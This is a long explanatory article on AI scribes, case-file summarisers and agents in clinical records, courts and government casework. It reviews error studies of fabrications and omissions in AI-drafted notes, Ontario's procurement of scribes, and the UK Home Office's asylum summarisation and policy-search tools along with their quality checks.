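# AI agents in court filings, medical records and government casework: safety, due process and accountability

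## What AI systems do with official records, and why records matter

Courts, hospitals and public agencies keep written records about people, and their staff now use artificial intelligence (AI) to write, summarize and fill in some of them. The software is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which produces text in response to text. A doctor may sign a clinical note that a program drafted from a recording of the appointment, and a judge may read a program's summary of a long filing before reading the filing. An error in such a document can affect someone's treatment or income long after the appointment or hearing, because other officials continue to rely on the document.

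### Four jobs

The most familiar use is turning speech into written notes. In clinics, an AI scribe usually records the conversation and drafts a note, and the doctor reviews the draft before it enters the medical record, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*. At University Hospital at Downstate, in Brooklyn, 50 physicians are trying one out. PYMNTS's *Doctors Stop Typing as AI Takes Over the Chart* reports that the vendor counted drafts for more than 900 patient visits there between May and late September 2026. The Kansas Department of Labor has automated the transcription of calls to its service centre, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), a survey of state court staff, includes a comment from a state judge who lost a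 clerk to budget cuts and now transcribes hearings with AI tools.

AI systems can summarise files that the reader doesn't have time to read in full. A physician meeting a patient with a twenty-year history can ask for a summary of the chart. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that some judges use AI to summarise lengthy filings. Summarisation also appears in the US government's published inventory of its AI uses, which Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) describes.

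In drafting, the model writes a new document that will go out under somebody's name. A hospital might use it to write discharge instructions, and a benefits agency might use it to write a letter explaining a decision. In court, the document could be a judge's order or a motion from a self-represented litigant (a party without a lawyer).

The remaining job is filling in and submitting forms. New Hampshire officials are working with Google's Gemini model to simplify how people submit their details when they start an unemployment claim, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. The clinical equivalent is entering an order for an X-ray from what the doctor said aloud. In the courts of England and Wales, such uses are still mostly proposals. The Law Society, which represents solicitors there, published a report in October 2026 on AI that acts with some autonomy.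 The law firm TLT's *Agentic AI In The Justice System* (2026) identifies the applications with the widest support in that report, which are modest: checking that a filing is complete, sending the case to the right place and listing it for a hearing.

### How a language model writes a summary

A language model works by continuing text. Developers train it to predict the next fragment across a huge body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve the predictions. To summarize an interview transcript, for example, the user, or the product they are using, gives the model the transcript and an instruction to condense it to a page. The model calculates which fragments are likely to come next, given the transcript, the instruction and the text it has produced so far. It adds one fragment and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete.

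The transcript strongly influences every step, which is why a summary can be largely accurate. But patterns from training also influence each step, and the basic procedure doesn't check finished sentences against the source. Suppose a patient comes in with a cough and the doctor never listens to her chest. Notes about coughs very often include a line about clear lungs, so that line is a likely continuation and can appear in the draft even though no examination took place. Content with no basis in the source is a fabrication, which many people call a hallucination.

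Omission is the opposite fault, where the output leaves out a relevant fact from the source. Any summary has to leave out most of its source, and a model tends to keep what summaries of that type usually include. It can easily drop an ordinary-sounding remark that matters only for a particular patient, such as when she mentions at the door that she has stopped taking her blood thinner.

Neither fault affects how well the text reads. A model produces false sentences by the same calculation as true ones, with the same grammar and professional tone. According to New Space Economy, a health care briefing from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that generative models can create results that are plausible but wrong. Hurried human notes often show where they are weak, with a half-finished line or a question mark, but a model's draft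 generally has no such marks unless someone has designed the product to add them. Omission is probably the harder fault to catch, because a reviewer can see and question a fabricated statement but will notice a missing one only by going back to the source or remembering the conversation.

### Drafting tools and agents

The damage an error does depends partly on what the system can do with its own output. A drafting tool produces text for a person to review. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to carry out several steps, such as reading a file, filling in a form and submitting it. If a drafting tool writes the wrong dose in a note, the error stays in a draft until a clinician signs it, but an agent with permission to place orders can send the wrong dose to the pharmacy before anyone reviews it. The difference is smaller in practice because people tend to accept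 a machine's output without checking it enough (psychologists call this automation bias), but a draft still gives someone the chance to catch the error.

Most AI systems now used on official records draft or summarise, but vendors are going further. Shiv Rao, who founded the scribe company Abridge, said in *The doctor's AI will see you now*, published in the technology company Nebius's The Infinite Loop, that "we can place your prescriptions or your diagnostic orders" as well as write the notes. Rao was describing a product he sells. He also spoke of setting the table for the doctor, which suggests that the doctor still confirms the order.

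It is less clear whether the Kansas labour department's new system uses a language model as an agent. The system transcribes calls and does what PYMNTS calls auto-adjudication, leaving staff to concentrate on the cases that need human judgement. Conventional software with fixed rules has settled simple claims for years, so automatic decisions alone are poor evidence that a language model is acting as an agent. According to TLT, the judiciary of England and Wales confirmed on 9 October 2026 that judges may use only approved tools and that no AI may decide a case.

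### What a record does

An official record is a document that an institution keeps and relies on as evidence of what happened. Most of the people who rely on it did not witness what it describes, and they may not be able to ask someone who did. For example, an emergency doctor reads the allergy list of a patient who is unconscious and can't be asked, and an appeal judge reads a transcript years after the witness gave evidence, when it is hard to question the witness again.

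American administrative law, which governs public agencies, depends on this use of records. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, traces how lawmakers and courts came to require agencies to give reasons and base them on a record, so that a judge with no expertise in, say, air pollution could still review a decision about it. The drawback, according to Caputo, is that judges often ask whether the agency's reasoning was plausible, when people care whether it was correct. This kind of review is only as good as the record, because an agency's reasoning can look sound when the record omits a relevant fact.

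A clerical step can decide the outcome of a case. An asylum applicant might describe her arrest over a three-hour interview and mention once that the police kept asking about her brother's political party. Refugee law protects people who face persecution for particular reasons, including political opinion, so that remark may be the strongest part of her claim. The official who decides the case works from a two-page summary. The UK Home Office has piloted this arrangement with AI. If the summary covers the arrest but omits the questions about the party, the official sees an ordinary criminal matter and never assesses her political claim. Smaller errors can do similar damage in benefits work. Axios reports that slightly different income figures on two aid applications can push people out of programmes for which they qualify.

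Some entries do more than report what happened. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, the philosopher John Searle starts from objects that function only because people collectively accept that they have a certain status, such as a twenty-euro note, whose paper and ink alone would buy nothing. His general formula is "X counts as Y in context C", and such rules can build on one another. Certain sounds count as an English sentence, certain sentences count as a promise, some promises count as a contract, and a contract of a particular kind counts as getting married. Facts that hold because an institution recognises them are called institutional facts. Searle's most useful example here is the bank account. The bank keeps a record of an amount rather than a drawer of the customer's cash, and changing the record changes the amount.

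A judgment debt works similarly, since the defendant owes the money because a court has entered judgment. Eligibility for a benefit does too. As long as the agency's system lists a woman as ineligible, she receives no payments, whatever she earns. A coded diagnosis falls somewhere between evidence and institutional fact. The code doesn't change whether a patient has diabetes, but it determines whether her insurer treats her as diabetic.

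Barry Smith, another philosopher, objected to part of this in a published exchange with Searle, *The Construction of Social Reality*. He argued that a blip on a computer disk represents money but is not money, and that Searle had confused the record of a thing with the thing. Searle partly accepts the point in his paper, treating bank money as an apparent counterexample to his original formula. The distinction is useful in a benefits office. If an entry represents something outside the file, such as last month's wages, a person can show that it is wrong by producing a payslip. If the entry itself creates her status, she has to get the institution to change it, and the status holds until then. Many files contain both kinds of entry, with the second based on the first, so a wage figure that an AI system got wrong can lead to a formal finding that she is ineligible.

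### The case for adoption

Human record-keeping is already slow and error-prone, and a fair assessment of AI systems has to take that into account. The Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts surveyed 116 judges and other court staff for a 2026 report. Some 59% had seen staff shortages in the past year, and half said that caseloads had grown over two years. Respondents in every role ranked data entry, which people mostly do themselves, as the most error-prone task in processing a case. The survey is small, and Thomson Reuters sells legal AI products. Its backlog figures are milder than talk of a crisis suggests, with about a quarter of respondents reporting growth, a similar share reporting a decline and the rest reporting no change. Courts in England and Wales still handle more than eight million paper forms a year, according to TLT.

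Agencies face surges in demand that ordinary staffing cannot absorb. When the pandemic began, calls to the Kansas labour department rose from 15,000 to 1.5 million a day, and each took 30 to 40 minutes to resolve, according to PYMNTS. State offices generally will have more work because, as Axios explains, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and the federal food-aid programme SNAP are moving to stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks. Florida's 2027 budget includes an AI system to check SNAP eligibility.

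Doctors complain of paperwork they have to finish at home. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 73% of those asked how AI might affect their wellbeing chose relief from administrative work. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a study that linked scribes to a modest fall in documentation time. The notes also got longer, which shifts some of the saved effort onto whoever reads them next.

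One argument for using AI in court filings is that it helps people who cannot afford a lawyer. A language model can give them a readable motion at little or no cost, and someone facing eviction may otherwise file no motion at all. Almost two-thirds of the court staff in the Thomson Reuters Institute survey see more AI-written filings from self-represented litigants, though 35% also blame AI for a rise in longer and inconsistent filings, which their offices have to process. In *Judges On AI*, Alan Albright, writing as a federal trial judge in Texas, argues for giving AI administrative work so that judges have more time for contested issues.

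All of this supports comparing an AI draft with what people actually write, such as the note a doctor types from memory at nine in the evening. But the comparison makes AI look better than it is in one respect. A fault in a widely used product can recur in every office that uses it, whereas a doctor's bad habits affect only that doctor's patients. The Law Society's report raises a similar concern, according to TLT's summary: agents working from poor data multiply their mistakes, so the courts should fix their basic digital systems first.

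### How far adoption has gone

In the American Medical Association's survey from January and February 2026, 28% of physicians used AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes. The same share used it to generate chart summaries, up from 12% in 2024. The survey's more widely quoted figure of 81% includes doctors who know that their practice has AI tools but don't use them; 72% use at least one, for any purpose.

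Federal judges use AI less often. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) wrote to a random sample of 502 judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, most commonly for legal research. Because the response rate was 22%, the true figures could be a good deal higher or lower. Judges enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply, and some who use it may have preferred not to say so.

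The best source on federal agencies is the government's own inventory, which lists 3,611 uses of AI. Caputo notes that agencies class 445 of them as high-impact, which makes them subject to minimum risk-management rules. Only 1,818 of the listed uses had reached deployment or a pilot, by Global Government Forum's count, so the total overstates what is running. The inventory also covers much besides language models, such as predictive statistics. As a rough guide to proportion, an earlier review by GAO (2025) found that generative AI made up 282 of 1,110 reported uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 uses the year before.

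Official adoption of AI can lag well behind staff use. In the Thomson Reuters Institute survey, just over 10% of respondents said their court had built AI into its operations, and more than 70% said theirs had not and had no plans to do so within a year. Yet an overwhelming majority already used AI in their own work, mostly public tools such as ChatGPT.

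## Turning a consultation into a clinical note

A device records the consultation, software transcribes the recording, a language model rewrites the transcript as a clinical note, and a clinician edits and signs it. Different errors arise at each stage, and some are much easier than others to notice in the finished note.

### From the recording to the signature

Gordon (2026), in *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence*, describes how she uses an AI scribe in her primary care practice in New Jersey. She asks the patient's permission, starts an app and leaves her phone on the desk. The phone picks up only what people say aloud. If she presses on a patient's abdomen and finds nothing wrong, the recording contains no evidence of the examination unless she mentions it. Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher, told Federal Practitioner that scribes systematically under-report such findings.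 A camera might help. *One note in three*, an audit of three commercial scribes by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment with simulated medication histories in which adding video to the sound removed almost all the omissions.

Speech recognition software then converts the audio into text and separates the speakers. Some errors are mishearings. A doctor interviewed for TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* points out that "do" and "don't" sound alike, and confusing them can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, found such errors in the National Health Service (NHS). In Fox and colleagues' audit, Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, became cetirizine, an antihistamine, probably because the names are similar.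 The software can also credit a remark to the wrong person. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describes a draft note that listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of earlier research, links transcription mistakes particularly to speakers from underrepresented groups, so these errors may not affect all patients equally.

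The language model then fits the transcript into a standard format, with sections for the patient's history, the examination and the doctor's conclusions. This format can contribute to errors. In one telephone consultation that Fox and colleagues used, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The draft note still had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. The model had apparently put the patient's account in the section meant for the doctor's observations.

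In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb spica (a splint that holds the thumb still), then immediately chose a wrist brace instead. Drafts from two products recorded the thumb spica as treatment given. A reviewer checking only for invented words would miss this error, because the clinician did say "thumb spica". Drafts can similarly record plans as events. One listed a heart tracing as done that day when the patient still had to arrange it with reception, and another recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions.

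Gaps in the audio can lead to invented details in the draft note. When a patient's name was inaudible, one draft gave the name as Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the draft listed an aspirin allergy. A hospital that relied on that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

The clinician reviews and signs the draft, but some doctors edit far more than others. Omissions are especially likely to be missed in this review, and Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, warns that they may be even harder to catch when the doctor has seen several more patients before checking the draft. Even so, under British guidance from July 2026, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to check is not a medical device, and Fox and colleagues note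 that the clinician's check is the basis for that position. Stanciuc counts 27 scribes in use in the NHS, none of which falls under medical device rules.

Later readers usually have only the signed note. Most scribe systems delete the recording after a set period, according to Gordon. A dermatologist who opens the rash note a year later may have no way to find out that nobody looked at the rash. The patient would know, but can ask for an amendment only after reading the note.

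### How often the drafts contain errors

Biro tested two commercial scribes with scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher read the patient's lines and a medical resident (a doctor in training) read the physician's. Two residents read each script for each product, which produced 44 draft notes. The residents found 127 errors, and 31 of the drafts (70%) had at least one. Omissions accounted for 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. A senior physician had edited the scripts for clarity, so the task may have been easier than in a real clinic.

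Taylor reports on real appointments at the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and assessed 356 of the drafts themselves. They found an omission in 18% of those drafts and a fabrication in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the draft misused something that people had said, for instance by attributing it to the wrong speaker. About two-thirds of the drafts raised no concern.

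The physicians also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error in the two most serious grades. One wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. The true rates could be higher, because the physicians were working from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and couldn't report the omission of a remark they had forgotten. They were also volunteers and early adopters, who may have been more forgiving than their colleagues.

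Fox and colleagues used language models to do most of the checking. They put 142 simulated consultations through three products and obtained 565 notes. Of the consultations, 102 came from public research collections, and the team wrote the other 40. One model searched every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 remained after a filter for importance. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled their disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the 565. Because several searches could find the same mistake, the team estimates that the 618 represent about 265 distinct errors.

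| Study | Drafts examined | Who looked for errors | Drafts with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro | 44, from scripted visits | Residents who had read the scripts aloud | 70% |
| Taylor | 356, from real visits | The treating physicians, from memory | About 32% |
| Fox and colleagues | 565, from simulated visits | Language models with orders to reject doubtful cases | 31.3% |

Two clinicians, one of them an author, checked 33 of the surviving findings between them and upheld 32. This is good evidence that the errors are real, but the 31.3% rate may not hold in a working clinic. The team replayed recordings or supplied transcripts, and real conversations are longer and messier. The products also had no patient record to consult. Some hospital systems fill in the patient's name and sex automatically, and excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%.

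The lead author, Sebastian Fox, works at Composo, which builds commercial tools for evaluating AI. The preprint's advice that buyers test scribes more carefully suits the company's business. However, the study didn't use Composo's commercial products, and the team has published its instructions and all 618 findings, so outsiders can check the findings against the transcripts.

### Why the rates disagree

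The last two rates in the table are almost identical, but this is probably a coincidence, because Fox and colleagues got very different results from the same material when they changed what counted as an error. They had the same model review 1,295 possible errors in 115 of the notes under two sets of instructions. The original instruction was to reject a possible error if there was any defensible case for doing so, and the model upheld 9.3% of them. The new instruction was to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable, and the model upheld 79.0%. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

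Either standard can be reasonable. Suppose a note mentions a penicillin allergy in the patient's history but leaves it off the allergy list. A strict reviewer could reject a complaint because the information is in the note, while a lenient one could uphold it because a nurse who checks the list before giving an injection won't see the allergy. The strict panel upheld 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%, one of the largest differences in the experiment.

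The measured error rate also depends on which model checks the notes. Under the same strict instruction, a model from a second company found errors in 54.8% of them, about double the first model's figure. Fox and colleagues don't claim that any of these figures is the true rate, but they have some evidence that the strict count is too low. They mixed 13 rejected findings, all of which the panel had rated important, in with the upheld ones, and the two clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. The clinicians accepted almost everything they saw, though, so they may have tended to agree that a flagged item was wrong.

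The number of omissions an audit finds depends especially on its method. Omissions make up between 54% and 86% of errors in the earlier audits with human reviewers that the team compared, but only 23.1% in this study. To uphold an omission, a reviewer has to decide that the missing fact belonged in the note, which is usually debatable. The panel accepted 6.1% of the possible omissions and 24.6% of the possible fabrications. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the panel had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. When the team counted the share of notes with an omission, as Taylor did, it got 15.4% against Taylor's 18%, so the products may be more alike than they appear from the published percentages.

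Studies also count errors in different units, which makes their results harder to compare. The largest sentence-by-sentence study, whose authors have ties to a vendor, found fabrications in 1.47% of note sentences, according to Fox and colleagues. A rate that low per sentence can still affect one note in three. If a note has 30 sentences and errors fall at random, about 36% of notes would contain at least one fabrication. Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower that share, but the same product can still look excellent or alarming depending on whether errors are counted by sentence or by note.

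NHS England tells hospitals to obtain a supplier's error rate before adopting its AI scribe, but neither it nor the British medicines regulator provides a standard method for measuring it. One vendor's preprint reports errors in 24.4% of its AI notes when an automated reviewer checked them and 6.2% when clinicians did. When a hospital compares two suppliers, a difference in their error rates could easily come from how the notes were reviewed rather than how accurate they were.

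Having a second model check each draft would help more with added or altered content than with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the audit, tested models that compare the note with the transcript and flag discrepancies. On a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing, they scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on notes with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on notes with something missing. They did better on omissions when made to list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive version of that method caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. A vendor that relies on ordinary automated checking is therefore likely to report too few omissions.

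### Ontario's test of 20 products

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 suppliers from which doctors can buy an AI scribe. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the agency chose them. During the purchasing process, every vendor received the same two simulated recordings and submitted the notes its system produced, and medical evaluators commented on the results. The auditors reviewed those comments but didn't test the products themselves.

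The notes from all 20 approved vendors contained inaccuracies. Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented information, such as "no masses found" when nobody on the recording had discussed masses. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both. These are counts of vendors, so the widely reported 60% for wrong drugs doesn't mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. Two recordings are too few to give a reliable error rate for any one product, but the results show that such errors were common across the market, even though every vendor knew the recordings were part of an evaluation.

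Even so, the results had little effect on who won approval. Accuracy was worth 4% of the points (20 of 530), while a presence in Ontario was worth 30%. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy, and because the category had no minimum score, a vendor could get zero and still qualify. The vendors also produced their notes out of the evaluators' sight. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but the auditors pointed out that a vendor could have run a recording several times and picked the best result.

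Supply Ontario rejected the recommendation to give accuracy and security more weight, arguing that its mandatory and technical criteria together already covered them adequately. It agreed to set minimum scores in future and to consider live demonstrations. Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, said that medical practitioners will always review the notes before a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). Official guidelines tell doctors to review the notes, but the Auditor General of Ontario found that the scribes weren't required to make doctors confirm that they had done so. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, some Ontario doctors who use scribes argued that the press had concentrated on the fabrications, when Supply Ontario's reliance on vendors' unverified claims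 about themselves mattered more.

### Comparison with notes that people write

Human notes have errors too, so these error counts don't show whether a scribe makes the record worse. Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration compared AI and human notes. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

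The human notes scored higher in all five cases. HealthDay (2026) reports that the widest gap was in a case of acute back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. Across the cases, the AI scribes did worst on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. NEJM Clinician mentions accented speech in two visits, background noise in one and masks in another. Federal Practitioner reports that the gap was larger with noise and masks, although the human note-takers heard the same audio.

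The rating scale, a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), has had reliability problems. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two ratings of the same emergency department notes barely correlated (0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). Reddy's team used six raters per note, which makes the scores steadier, and inconsistent raters are unlikely to explain a 23-point gap. The small differences that other studies report on the same scale deserve more caution.

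In one of those studies, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, the AI notes instead scored higher, averaging 37.06 out of 40 against 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. The study compares 18 pairs of notes, each with one by a clinician and one by a scribe for the same outpatient appointment. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy, but the AI notes were more thorough and better organised. The small sample may explain part of the disagreement, and so may working conditions. Reddy's note-takers worked from recordings as part of a study, whereas these clinicians' notes came from their current practice, with its usual interruptions.

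AI scribes can also be compared with the professional scribes some hospitals employ to take notes for doctors. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which an AI scribe and human scribes produced notes of similar quality for adults. The AI notes were worse for children, and physicians added more text to them than to the human scribes' notes.

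*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI drafts with physicians' notes in five specialties. Raters found fabricated content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The researchers have ties to Suki, which sells the scribe they tested, so a result that favours the physicians is more credible than one that favoured the AI would have been. The physicians' 20% is hard to interpret because doctors do write down things that never came up, for example when they paste in a standard list of normal findings, but raters answering a single yes-or-no question may also have marked reasonable inferences as fabrications.

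Together, these studies suggest that an unedited AI draft is usually worse than a note that a person writes with care, and may be about as good as a note from a busy clinic. A doctor is supposed to edit the draft before it enters the chart, but a clinical informatics fellow who led another study of scribes told Federal Practitioner that no research had yet examined the edited notes.

### What doctors gain

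The best evidence of benefits comes from randomised trials. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reviews two. In the larger trial, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes or to their usual note-writing. Both groups with scribes reported a lower workload on a standard questionnaire, by 39.9 points with one product and 31.7 with the other. Work exhaustion also fell. The physicians knew whether they had a scribe, which can influence how tired they say they feel.

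The trial's findings on time were less clear. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, reports mixed results and adds that both products continued to make clinically significant mistakes. The review's pooled estimate for documentation time was a small average saving, but the uncertainty ranged from a large saving to a moderate increase. The review also found that effects on burnout varied enough between settings that a clinic adopting a scribe might see no improvement. The observational study that Wong summarised, which found a modest saving and longer notes, is reasonably consistent with these results.

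Studies without a control group tend to sound more impressive. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six American health systems, and burnout among those in outpatient clinics fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. The scribe may have caused some of that drop, but without a comparison group, its effect can't be separated from that of a new tool's novelty or a quieter month at work.

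Measuring time saved can miss other benefits of less typing. Gordon likes her scribe mainly because she can look at the patient instead of the screen. She also worries that health systems will fill any time she saves with more appointments. If that happens, doctors will have more drafts to check and less time to check each one. The Lukac trial covered more than 48,000 visits with a scribe, but it relied on physician surveys for information about errors, and nobody audited the notes.

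## Summarising and checking case files in public agencies

Public agencies use AI to summarise case files for officials and to search the files for mistakes before a payment goes out. An official who decides an asylum claim or a benefits case works mainly from the file and may never have met the person, unlike a doctor who signs an AI-drafted note after seeing the patient. In the best-documented examples, from the UK Home Office and several US states, staff still make the decisions, so these systems are not AI agents.

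### The Home Office's asylum tools

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has two AI tools for asylum casework. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search is a chatbot for looking up the ministry's notes on conditions in different countries. A caseworker might ask how the police in a country treat members of an opposition party, and the chatbot would find and summarise the relevant notes. Both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend the tools.

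Both tools write new text, so either can introduce fabrications or omissions. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that the policy tool has a further weakness, because the country notes it summarises are already summaries. As a safeguard, the Home Office requires caseworkers to open the full note as well.

The minister responsible, Alex Norris, told Parliament that the summarisation tool had become operational as of 27 April 2026, in an answer that Parallel Parliament dates to 28 April. Earlier accounts conflict. In January, Open Rights Group expected a full rollout that month. On 20 April, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), Norris said that the summarisation and policy tools were both in use, but also that the summarisation tool was not yet operational. Every asylum caseworker has had the policy tool since July 2025.

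The Home Office was still defending both tools in late October. Its spokesperson told WIRED that the tools "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding. Under this description, the caseworker has the authority to decide, but a summary can still influence the decision by affecting what the caseworker looks for in the transcript.

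### What the pilots measured

The time savings that ministers cite come from small Home Office trials in 2024, reported in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). For each tool, the department compared caseworkers who had it with colleagues who didn't, and both groups logged their own cases.

| | Case summarisation | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
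| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged | 334 with the tool, 95 without | 270 with the tool, 214 without |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes was a 32% saving, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript, which is hard to reconcile with the assurance that caseworkers read everything. A more innocent explanation is that people read a document faster when they already know what it is about, and some caseworkers told the evaluators that the summary refreshed their memory of a case. But a caseworker who skims a transcript for the points in the summary is unlikely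 to notice a point that the summary left out.

The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions from each group, and a similar proportion in each met its quality standard. The reviewers didn't attribute any of the faulty decisions to the tool. The evaluation doesn't give the sample size, and the pilot was too small to test fully whether the tool affected some groups of claimants differently.

The biggest limitation is that technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it. They withdrew 9% of the summaries for being inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The reassuring result on decision quality therefore applies only to summaries that a specialist had approved.

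Even after this screening, 23% of the 26 survey respondents, probably six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. The summaries also didn't link their statements to the supporting passages in the transcript. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the whole interview, and some said this lost them most of the time they had saved. The designers had left the links out to keep the pilot technically simple. Only 42% of respondents thought the summary contained the right amount of information, although 77% said it helped them understand the case quickly.

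The policy tool saved more time than the summaries but was less popular. Its users saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. They reported getting enough information and references for 82% of their queries. Just over half wanted to keep using it, compared with 65% for the summaries. Some saw no advantage over searching the country notes directly.

### How the Home Office checks summaries now

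In April 2026, a member of Parliament asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers. In reply, Norris cited caseworkers' duty to read all the evidence and routine quality checks on interviews and decisions. He also described an inbox where staff could report errors in the policy tool, and said the department was setting up similar arrangements for the summaries. He didn't mention any screening of the summaries.

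Specialists now check a small sample of summaries from live use. Between April and July they assessed 203, and 22% failed, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Of 56 that went to a second review, 30 failed again, so specialists confirmed a failure in about 15% of the sample. Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%.

The comparison is loose because the specialists used different criteria. Illingworth quotes the Home Office's explanation of its five-criterion marking form. A summary fails if it isn't useful for getting oriented in the case or if it scores badly for factual consistency. The form also scores relevance, which covers whether the summary leaves out the most important facts, but a low relevance score doesn't fail the summary. In the pilot, however, missing information was a reason for removal. The asylum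 applicant's summary, which describes her arrest but not the questions about her brother's political party, is entirely consistent with the transcript, and a specialist might well find it a useful introduction to the case. The official failure rate could therefore miss the most damaging omissions.

Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries. The Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries it produced, so the estimate uses the department's average caseload of 17,515 a month, or roughly 70,000 over four months. The true number of summaries could be much lower, since a case can be open for a month without anyone summarising an interview. A random sample of 203 would still be large enough to show whether failures are common, but checking a sample only measures how often summaries fail. In the pilot, specialists kept faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers,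 whereas most summaries now reach a caseworker without a specialist having read them.

Caseworkers don't seem to be noticing the difference, or at least they aren't reporting it. The inbox received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. Even if the Home Office produced only a tenth as many summaries as Open Rights Group estimates, a 15% failure rate would mean about 1,000 poor summaries. The routine quality checks are unlikely to find them either, because the checks cover whether the caseworker considered all the documents, but not the summary itself.

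Open Rights Group also claims that the summaries have no quality assurance, but that is too strong, because the group itself describes the sampling. Its criticism is better founded for the policy tool. Norris told Parliament in April that specialists were still testing it, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had stopped.

There is little sign so far that the pilot's time savings have made the asylum system faster. Open Rights Group calculated that there were about 42% fewer initial decisions a month on average since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. Staffing, policy changes or a different mix of cases could account for both changes, so these figures don't show that the tools slow caseworkers down.

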